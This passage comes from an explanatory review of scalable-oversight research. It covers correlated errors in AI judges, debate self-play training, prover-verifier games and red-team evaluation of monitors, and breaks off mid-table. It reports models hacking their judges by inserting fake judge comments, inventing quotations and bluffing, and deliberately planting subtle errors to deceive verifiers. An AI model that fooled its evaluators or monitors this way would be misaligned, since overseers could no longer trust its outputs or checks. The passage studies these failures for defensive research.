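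Even judges that work differently can make mostly the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with models such as Jev, which write no explanation and only assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers. Both kinds judged work that people had already graded, including chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies. The researchers expected the two kinds to make different mistakes, but when Jev was confidently wrong, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 50.3%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors.

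Some of these may not be errors in the usual sense. Jev and the language models graded more strictly than people on six of the seven sets that used graded scales, perhaps because the human graders followed unwritten conventions. Either way, a second AI judge that agrees with the first adds little evidence that the first was right.

### How far a jury can help

A jury is the obvious remedy for a weak or biased judge. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) shows that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the conditions for this: the jurors choose between two options, are equally competent, are each more likely to be right than wrong, and vote independently.

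Under those conditions, even the weak truth advantage of 0.2 would be enough. A single unbiased juror would be right 55% of the time, and a majority of 101 such jurors would be right 84% of the time. The next table adds the 3-to-1 bias in two ways. In one, the favoured side is chosen at random for each juror. In the other, all the jurors favour the same side.

| Jurors | No bias | Separate biases | Shared bias |
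|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 54% | 54% |
| 3 | 57% | 56% | 54% |
| 11 | 63% | 60% | 53% |
| 101 | 84% | 77% | 50% |

Adding jurors improves a jury's accuracy more slowly when each juror has a separate bias. If the jurors share a bias, a large jury almost always votes for the favoured side, which is correct half the time, so it is slightly less accurate than a single juror.

Whether researchers can keep a shared bias from favoring the same side for every juror depends on its cause. If every juror prefers the first speaker, researchers can randomize which side each juror hears first. But a preference for longer speeches or a false belief about the subject favors the same side in any order, so only jurors who don't share it can correct it.

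This is why researchers have proposed building juries from different models. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Verga and colleagues that a panel of small models from different families can outperform one large judge, but its own results are much less encouraging. It tested how well 16 small open models could judge whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems were correct, given a reference answer. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and juries of three drawn from the five best judges added only 0.06 percentage points. Three judges of that accuracy with independent errors would have reached about 97%.

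Part of the overlap could come from faults in the answer key, because competent judges would then all be marked wrong on the same questions. But the debate experiments on people and AI models also suggest that AI judges share errors. Weighting votes by confidence raised the accuracy of human panels, while Carro and colleagues found no way of combining AI judges that significantly improved accuracy. If models are confidently wrong about the same questions, as Rao and Callison-Burch found, giving confident votes more weight can lower accuracy.

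The size of the overlap sets a limit on what extra jurors can add. If every pair of jurors has a correlation of $\rho$ between their votes, the average vote of $n$ jurors is as noisy as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This number can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.2, eleven jurors are worth about 3.7 independent ones, and no jury is worth more than five. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two.

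A developer choosing an extra juror should therefore look at which questions it gets right, not just how many. A somewhat less accurate juror can add more than another strong one if it is right on questions the rest get wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest designing future judges so that each kind correctly judges the questions the other gets wrong.

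## What training both sides against each other does

A judge's biases can do more harm in training than in a single set of debates, because the model has time to find whatever sways the judge. Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a training method, but most experiments have used finished models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* is one exception, and its QuALITY experiment produced a small gain. The largest test so far is the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

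### How self-play training works

In that experiment, one set of weights plays both sides:

1. The model receives a problem and instructions to act as solver. It reasons in private, then writes a solution.
2. The same model receives the problem, the solution and instructions to act as critic. It again reasons in private, then writes a critique.
3. A weaker judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times. The solver's reward is *r*, its share of the votes, and the critic's is 1 − *r*.
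4. The training algorithm adjusts the shared weights to make well-rewarded text more likely in each role. The judge's weights never change.

To identify which text led to the reward, the algorithm picks one turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and has the model write several versions of that turn. Suppose the model writes four critiques of one solution, and the solver gets 2, 4, 4 and 6 of the eight votes, respectively. The critic's rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which average 0.5. A typical algorithm then makes the first critique more likely and the last one less likely.

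Developers plan to keep only the solver's first answer, so the main question is how often that answer is right. Judge accuracy matters less here than in other uses of debate. Suppose 75% of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is correct only 39% of the time, but it accepts right solutions at four times the rate of wrong ones, so training still favours right ones. A judge that accepts 95% of both kinds is correct 72.5% of the time, but training with it doesn't favour right solutions over wrong ones.

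### Why identical models can play an uneven game

Even when two copies of the same model compete, one may have the easier role. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models by having them play simple competitive games against themselves. In some of these, such as tic-tac-toe, the player who moves first has an advantage. If one role wins 80% of the time and the algorithm compares every reward with an overall average of 0.5, most moves in that role look good and most moves in the other look bad. *SPIRAL* therefore compares each reward with the average for the same role, which keeps the imbalance from distorting what the model learns but doesn't make the game itself even.

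The model can also affect which role has the advantage. In *SocialGym* (2026), each of ten models played hidden-role games against itself. In one of these, Werewolf, a few secret werewolves try to outlast the villagers. The werewolves won 37% of games when GPT-5-mini played every role and 90% when Gemma3-12B did. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against other models, so they probably did worse against GPT-5-mini villagers because it was also good at catching werewolves.

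In a debate about a solution, the critic has the advantage of going second. Kenton and colleagues point out that the critic can adapt its critique to the solution, while the solver has to write one that withstands any critique. However, the solver may be right more often, because the critic earns its reward by attacking every solution, including the right ones. If 75% of solutions are right, a perfect judge gives the solver 75% of the votes. If two equally capable players each won half the time, at least a quarter of the verdicts would be wrong.

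### The solver without a critic

The DeepMind model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model started slightly below that score and soon exceeded it.

Kenton and colleagues first trained the solver without a critic, using only the judge's votes as its reward. The solver's accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert comments pretending to be the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to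 500 and became more superficial.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found an even wider gap between reward and accuracy when small models trained on school mathematics with no opposing critic. The judge's pass rate for a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%. Changing the judge would not have solved the problem, because after training, judges from three model families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before. For 117 of those, none of the judges had accepted the answer before training.

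### What the critic changed

To track how closely verdicts followed the truth, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let $p$ be the share of solutions that are right and $q$ the share that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts right solutions at a rate of $a$ and wrong ones at a rate of $b$, then

$$\text{MCC} = (a - b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 85% and an MCC of 0.58. If the judge later accepts 74 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 79%, but the MCC falls to 0.34.

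The MCC fell steadily without a critic as the solver learned to fool the judge, but stayed stable for much longer with one. Kenton and colleagues also trained the solver on the true answers to estimate the best achievable result.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | Held steady |
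| True answers | 77.3% | Held steady |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the true answers, a gain of only about 2 percentage points. The estimate compares three training runs without a critic with four that had one. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty, because they counted repeated attempts at a problem as independent.

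They consider it more important that accuracy held steady. On a task without known answers, developers cannot see when accuracy has peaked, so they would not know when to stop training. But some of the delay in judge hacking may be due to slower learning, because the debate runs adjusted the weights by a quarter as much at each step and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower learning is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

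Two players who improve at the same pace keep a steady win rate, so a steady rate does not show whether they have stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues therefore paired each solver with critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and each critic with solvers from slightly earlier and later. The solver seemed to improve for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. Neither seemed to cycle through strategies that beat the opponent's latest strategy but lost to older ones.

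The rewards influenced the critic more than its instructions did. In one version, the critic was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely by the end, when it behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. It pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

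The same happened to a solver instructed to give wrong answers. At first it followed the instruction, and once revealed it by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." By late in training it was solving problems normally, and its peak accuracy was about the same as other solvers'. This is encouraging but a fairly mild test, as Kenton and colleagues say, because a model may abandon an instruction more easily than a goal it has learned.

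### The word limit

These results depended on a limit on how much the critic could write. Kenton and colleagues report that in early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time with long critiques, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The solver had finished writing before the critic began, whereas two equally skilled debaters with the same job might have cancelled out each other's advantage from length. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length.

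The limits kept the game balanced, and accuracy was similar under all three, but a critic with 150 words became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. But a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, which is the kind a judge needs the most help with. The researchers consider finding less restrictive ways to balance the game an essential next step.

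The critic could learn to recognise errors, but it had trouble convincing the judge. In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to train only the critic. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its votes too erratic. In either case, a more capable critic would not fully solve the problem.

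### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to under 50 words. They compared training without a critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the solver. The judge's MCC held up best with the rebuttal and worst without a critic, and the solver's accuracy ranked the same way. With the rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate as when it trained with the ordinary judge and a critic. In preliminary runs, the rebuttal made no difference with the ordinary judge, whose MCC was already stable.

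In the debates, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver used capital letters in its rebuttals and accused the critic of misconduct. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. The two sides' tricks may have partly cancelled each other out, but the researchers do not know exactly why debate kept the judge's performance stable.

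Kenton and colleagues do not consider a dishonest critic a failure in itself. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they care only about the solver's first answer. This is reasonable if developers discard the critic's part. But the solver and critic share their weights, so the model that learns to solve problems also learns to bluff. The experiment did not test whether the bluffing carries over to other tasks.

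### A similar experiment with a worse critic

Another team trained a solver and critic on mathematics at about the same time, also with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. It condemned solutions so harshly that the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solver in the first and attack in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver can still improve under these conditions, as with the judge that accepts only 20% of correct solutions but an even smaller share of wrong ones.

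Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the task. The other team's problems were easier, and its model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve and assess most of them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why that team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With few real errors left to learn about, the critic may have had more to gain from rhetoric.

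The task cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic also came to dominate the game on hard problems, with a capable model, before it had a word limit. That limit probably matters at least as much as the task. A 768-token turn can hold several times as many words as DeepMind's limit allowed. Training the other team's critic under a 100-word limit would help separate the two explanations.

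### Does the critic have to improve?

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, imitated training without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results. The researchers simulated a better player by favouring the versions the judge preferred.

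To imitate a better solver, they drew $n$ solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one with the highest score. If the $N$ solutions have ranks from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), the chance of keeping the solution with rank $k$ is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With $N = 50$ and $n = 10$, this gives the best-scoring solution an 18.3% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a random draw. A better critic favours the critiques that lower a solution's score most, and the solver takes those critiques into account when choosing a solution.

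On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best made the solver less accurate, but adding an ordinary critic fixed this. Improving the critic made almost no further difference on these problems, and almost none on computer-checkable proofs or ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, an older version of the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier. On the puzzles, though, choosing the solutions the judge liked best raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. A rebuttal helped with programming and the puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs.

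An example with invented numbers shows why an ordinary critic may be enough. The figures are the judge's confidence that each solution is right.

| Solution | No critic | Average critique | Strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 65% | 60% |
| Wrong | 90% | 55% | 20% |

Without a critic, the solver would choose the wrong solution. An average critique is enough to reverse that choice, and the strongest one only widens the gap. Similarly, in a follow-up analysis posted with the study, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the strongest critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

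A better critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, apparently because it could find an input on which the program failed. One question concerned a random walk on a star-shaped network. The walker starts at the centre and paints each point it visits, and the program must calculate the average number of moves until every point is painted. The proposed program used a guessed formula, which gives 6 moves for a centre with two points attached. A weak critique also arrived at 6 and found no counterexample, so the judge still thought the program 59% likely to be right. A strong critique gave 4 as the answer, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

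The true answer is 5. The first move paints one of the points, and reaching the other takes four more moves on average. The strong critique correctly rejected the formula, but its own figure was wrong, and the judge missed the mistake. Favouring critiques that persuade the judge rewards a specific counterexample even when the critic has miscalculated it.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that training against a fixed critic worked no better than training without one, so they consider it essential to train both sides. The two results may be compatible, because Gould and colleagues' solver could only choose among 50 solutions written in advance, while a solver in real training can keep changing until it finds something that a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a better critic might start to matter under stronger optimisation. The main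 comparison used only 28 questions and debaters with no private reasoning, and the researchers regard the value of improving the critic as unresolved.

### What the debaters can learn from verdicts

*When Debate Fails* trained language models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, to test whether training finds the strategies predicted by the proofs. Although the rewards followed the theory, the models either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. The dominant strategies in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* are meant to avoid this kind of instability.

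Lechner and colleagues model the learning problem mathematically. A proposer answers a question and a responder challenges the answer. Neither knows in advance which arguments the judge will accept. They have to learn this from the verdicts, and they never see the true answers.

In one example, the same question comes up every round. The correct answer is 0 or 1, and the proposer can support its answer with one of two arguments. The strong argument always leads the judge to the correct answer. If the proposer uses the weak one, the judge believes whatever the responder says. The proposer has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the responder always agrees with the proposer, the judge then approves the wrong answer, so the proposer has no reason to change and stays wrong. If the responder always disagrees, the proposer loses until it combines the correct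 answer with the strong argument, which takes 1.5 failed attempts on average.

The agreeable responder is useless, but theorists usually rank strategies by their worst case, which does not show this. A proposer with the strong argument beats every responder, so all responders have the same worst case, which is losing every round. Lechner and colleagues suggest measuring regret instead, which leaves out the rounds that no responder could have won. The example is less of a worry for DeepMind's training, where the critic gained from every vote it won and soon stopped agreeing.

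Opponents can do badly even when both minimise their worst-case regret. In a second example, the debaters already know the correct answer to every question but one. When the responder objects, the judge accepts a correct answer only if the proposer has picked the right one of two arguments, and the right choice varies unpredictably between questions. An honest proposer may therefore lose half the rounds. No strategy can guarantee better, so a proposer that keeps giving wrong answers to the remaining question half the time can also count as optimal. Debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, because they learn the missing answer from a single verdict. The example shows a weakness in ranking strategies by their worst case, not that all opponents would fail.

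Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters already share the goal of making few mistakes, and a developer cannot assume that. Kenton and colleagues warn that models with bad aims could work together to fool the judge, and they rely on competition during training to prevent this.

Wrong verdicts are a problem for cooperating debaters too. Suppose the debaters would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, and the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases the debaters must make a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$, as if each wrong verdict could force them to start learning again. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answer after each prediction, the number of mistakes is at most about $k$ plus terms that grow more slowly. If 1% of the verdicts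 in 10,000 rounds are wrong ($k = 100$) and $d = 20$, then $kd$ is 2,000, or 20% of the rounds. The figure for ordinary online learning is about 165, or 1.7%. Both figures leave out constant factors.

This is also a worst case. DeepMind's judge made mistakes throughout training, and the solver's accuracy still rose from below 66.7% to 74.7%. The judge's errors did the most damage in the runs where the solver had no critic and learned to cause those errors.

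## Prover-verifier games, where one model plays both the helpful and the deceptive side

The judge in DeepMind's experiment kept any weaknesses it started with, because training never changed its weights. A prover-verifier game also trains the judge, called the verifier, to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the deceptive or "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

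### Completeness and soundness

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* borrows two requirements from the theory of interactive proofs. For yes-or-no questions, a verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it to answer yes when the right answer is yes. It is sound if no prover can get it to answer yes when the right answer is no. Both requirements are needed because a verifier could be complete just by always answering yes, or sound just by always answering no.

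The 2021 game has a single prover that always argues that the answer is yes, so it is helpful when that is true and deceptive when it isn't. In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue pixels contained a blue plus sign. It could process only part of the grid, so it needed the prover to point it to a location. After training, the prover gave the position of the plus if there was one, and otherwise pointed to the patch that looked most like a plus, in which case the verifier answered no.

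### Why the verifier has to commit first

Whether a game rewards good verifiers depends on who chooses a strategy first. Suppose the prover chooses first, and yes and no are equally common. The prover's loss on each question is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the verifier gives to yes. If the prover's messages are informative, the verifier might learn to give yes a probability of 99% when yes is correct and 1% when it is not. The prover's average loss is then about 2.31. If the prover instead sends messages that reveal nothing, the verifier can do no better than give yes 50% every time, and the loss falls to 0.69. The prover therefore does best by revealing nothing, which leaves the verifier at chance.

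If the verifier commits first to looking where the prover points and saying yes only if it sees a blue plus, the prover's best reply is to point to one whenever there is one. The 2021 paper proves that when the verifier commits before it sees the question and the prover then replies as well as it can, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols, provided such a protocol exists.

The verifier must commit to a strategy before it sees the question. Otherwise, it could choose "always say yes" whenever the answer is yes, and would learn nothing about checking. If both players choose their strategies simultaneously, a complete and sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

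The theorem also restricts the players' strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) found in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that it can fail without these restrictions. They describe a problem that has a valid protocol, but where an equilibrium need not be valid and a valid protocol need not be an equilibrium.

Neural networks learn gradually, so neither player in the 2021 experiments truly committed to a strategy first. To test the result, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, or directly searched for messages that would fool it. In the plus-sign task, the verifier still rejected at least 99% of false claims. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none, although it had seemed reliable with that prover.

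### One language model in two roles

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family, using school mathematics problems with known answers. One model played both provers, and for the sneaky role they told it to include a subtle flaw that changed the answer, supposedly as a study aid. Their definition of soundness also relies on parity between the provers, because it only requires the verifier to withstand deceptive provers from the same family as the helpful one. They reason that a supervisor needs protection from the kind of model that is supplying the answers.

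Training proceeds in rounds:

1. A fresh verifier trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, written by the starting prover and the provers from earlier rounds.
2. A fresh prover trains against that verifier, with its role chosen at random each time. If a solution scores above average, the prover gains that score when the solution suits its role and loses it otherwise. Any solution that scores below average costs it one point.
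3. In the main run, the round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.

Even when one model plays both roles, its helpful and deceptive solutions can look different. With another reward, which put more weight on playing the assigned role, the two provers developed different styles, and a very small model could tell them apart. A verifier can then succeed in training by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. With the main reward, the provers also became easy to tell apart in the first round, but in the last round the small model could do little better than guess.

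The sneaky prover needed more training in each successive round to fool the verifier. Sharing weights with the helpful prover might have limited it, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers only to be sneaky. After the initial round, none of these provers managed to fool verifiers built with 1% of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. Some attacks on verifiers built with 0.1% kept working until round 4.

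The mistakes that fooled the verifier also became subtler. One early solution speculated about whether a lemonade seller's relatives had put pressure on him. A later one answered a problem about two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Each gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution set out every step clearly but gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore concluded that the flatmates needed four gallons and would pay $100 each, when the correct answer is three gallons and $75 per person.

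The size of the verifier mattered a great deal.

| Verifier's computing power, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | Unstable training and weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow |
| 0.1% to 1.6% | Verifiers that became harder to fool over the rounds |
| 100% | Accurate provers with solutions that were hard to follow, and verifiers that did not become harder to fool |

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They cannot rule out that other training settings would have worked better for the largest and smallest verifiers. Still, the two provers were equally capable in every row, so the trouble here came from the verifier being as capable as the provers.

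### Human checkers and the legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues designed the 2024 experiment to make solutions legible, meaning easy for people to check. For comparison, they trained a prover only to reach the right answer. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

They then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgments. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to check as those of the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness.

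There is much less evidence about how well people resist the sneaky prover. In a pilot study with only ten people, accuracy on its solutions fell from round to round. However, the participants saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. If the decline is real, the training that helped a small verifier resist deception also produced solutions that deceived people better.

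Training the prover to be legible also made it less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a prover trained only for correctness.

More recent models show a looser version of this trade-off. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how often weak models could reach the right answer when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. Across 12 open models, the more accurate ones tended to write less useful reasoning (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first, so an accurate model can still write reasoning that weaker models can use.

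### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues had suggested that one model could find the answer and another could write the explanation. Kim and Lee tested this idea. They first trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work to make it easier to check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it must argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it is given the correct one to avoid. The verifier again learns to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

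When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation is wrong too, so training lowers the faithful translator's reward for making such a solution convincing. Kim and Lee prove that if the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and the protocol is complete and sound. The solver can make mistakes as long as the verifier rejects them.

The solver and translator were both Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. These are small models from 2023 and 2024.

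| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. But the ordinary game lost far more accuracy here than in 2024, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, and that this may be another main cause of its low score.

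They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their examples gives some reason to doubt it. The task is to find the total number of books a library lent over two days, given that it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, both translators write 42 and then 3 × 42 = 126. The faithful one then gives the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition, and the sneaky one gives 126. The faithful solution is short and tidy, but readers have to work out the missing addition themselves to see why it is right and the other is wrong.

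### How a weak deceiver gives false assurance

A verifier that is rarely fooled may be good at checking, or it may have faced a poor deceiver. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) worked out how much the deceiver's skill matters. In their game, Arthur classifies an image from a small piece of it. Merlin picks a piece to help him, and Morgana picks one to make him name the wrong class. Arthur does not know which of them picked the piece, and he may answer "Don't know!"

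Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can cheat by using a code. Suppose every picture of a boat or an island shows both sea and sky. Merlin could send a piece of sea for every boat and a piece of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, although neither piece is evidence of a boat or an island. Morgana can exploit the code by sending the sky from a picture of a boat, which Arthur would then classify as an island.

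The quality of Merlin's evidence is its precision, the chance that another image containing the same piece belongs to the same class. With two equally common classes, useless evidence has a precision of 50%. Let $\epsilon_c$ be Arthur's error rate with Merlin and $\epsilon_s$ the rate at which Morgana fools him, each taken for the worse of the two classes. Then

$$\text{precision} \ge 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\epsilon_s/\alpha}$$

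Here $\alpha$ is Morgana's success rate, relative to Merlin's, at finding a convincing piece in images where one exists. The number $\kappa$ is at least 1, and is larger if pieces spread across many images of one class are concentrated in a few images of the other.

Suppose that both error rates are 5% and $\kappa$ is 1.

| Morgana's success relative to Merlin's | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
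| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 5% | 44% |

Arthur gets the same test results in every row, but the guarantee is worthless in the last one. Wäldchen and colleagues apply this to an auditor checking whether a company's hiring software secretly selects by sex. The auditor can run a Morgana against the software, but the test proves little unless that Morgana has as much computing power as the company's Merlin.

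In a small experiment, the classifier, Arthur, was trained to accept only men, while Merlin was penalised for revealing a person's sex. When Arthur did not have to resist Morgana, Merlin hid the information by pointing to education for men and working hours for women. When Arthur did have to resist her, Merlin revealed sex as the reason. Under a heavier penalty, Merlin could no longer communicate it, and accuracy fell to 45%.

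Giving one language model both the helpful and deceptive roles, as Kirchner and colleagues did, makes a very weak deceiver less likely. The model may still do better in one role than the other, because it may be much better at solving problems than at inventing convincing mistakes, or its earlier training may have discouraged deception. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports two stress tests in which a verifier model rejected most of the wrong answers that a prover was told to defend. Those tests measure resistance to one prover, but the paper argues that a model can serve as a reliable checker only if its chance of accepting a false claim stays below some limit for every possible prover strategy.

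### Compared with debate

The verifier sees one solution at a time, with no opponent to point out mistakes in it, so it is closer to a judge in consultancy than to one in debate. This can make it less accurate. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which no single piece of evidence gives any information about the class, but two pieces together can identify it. A judge who receives evidence from both Merlin and Morgana can always be right, but if Arthur has to judge each piece separately, even the best strategy leaves error rates of one third.

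In return, the verifier can learn from its mistakes, and developers need the deceptive prover only during training. But training requires problems with known answers, while debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. *SPC* (2025), which trains a critic against a sneaky generator of faulty reasoning steps, shows one way to label individual steps. A model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. These labels still depend on knowing the final answer.

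The verifier is at chance when it accepts correct and incorrect solutions equally often. Kirchner and colleagues ended each round of their main run near this point, when the verifier's average scores for correct and incorrect solutions had become equal. A new verifier could then learn from the solutions that had fooled the old one. Two equally capable provers therefore don't keep the verifier at chance as long as it can keep learning and can detect the mistakes. If developers stop training the verifier while a deceptive prover continues to train, the verifier's accuracy may fall to chance or below. More training would not help with an obfuscated argument, where the verifier cannot tell a sound solution from a flawed one.

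A verifier that lacks knowledge of the subject can fail even without a deceptive prover. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model defend its own answers while another questioned it, with no special training for either. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 77% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers without revision. Those answers were right 84.2% of the time, about 30 percentage points more often than the rest. On the harder and broader Humanity's Last Exam, this gap disappeared for some weaker pairs of models, and in some cases the accepted answers were less accurate than the rejected ones.

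## Red team against blue team at equal capability

When a red team attacks a set of safeguards and a blue team defends them, researchers count how often each succeeds. The researchers know which actions were attacks, so they can check every decision the blue team made. They do this to estimate how well the same safeguards would work against a deployed AI system that was trying to do harm, when nobody would know which actions were attacks.

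### What chance means when attacks are rare

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy in most debates, but here a blue team can score much higher without detecting any attacks, because attacks are usually much rarer than harmless actions. Suppose an AI system takes 100,000 actions, and 1 in 1,000 is an attack. A blue team that never raises an alarm judges 99,900 of them correctly, which is 99.9% accuracy, but stops none of the 100 attacks.

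Two other rates are more informative. The detection rate is the share of attacks that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that do. If the blue team learns nothing from what it sees, these rates are equal. Both are zero for a blue team that never raises an alarm, and both are 50% for one that flags half of all actions at random.

Most monitors give each action a suspicion score and raise an alarm above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless action, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means the scores rank attacks no better than chance, and 1 means every attack scores higher than every harmless action. The area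 is the nearest equivalent to a debate judge's accuracy, because it is how often the monitor would correctly pick the attack from a pair of one attack and one harmless action.

The table compares four invented blue teams on the same 100,000 actions. Monitor A catches most attacks but also flags 1% of harmless actions. Monitor B recognises half the attacks with certainty but cannot distinguish the other half from harmless actions.

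| Blue team | Attacks caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.5 |
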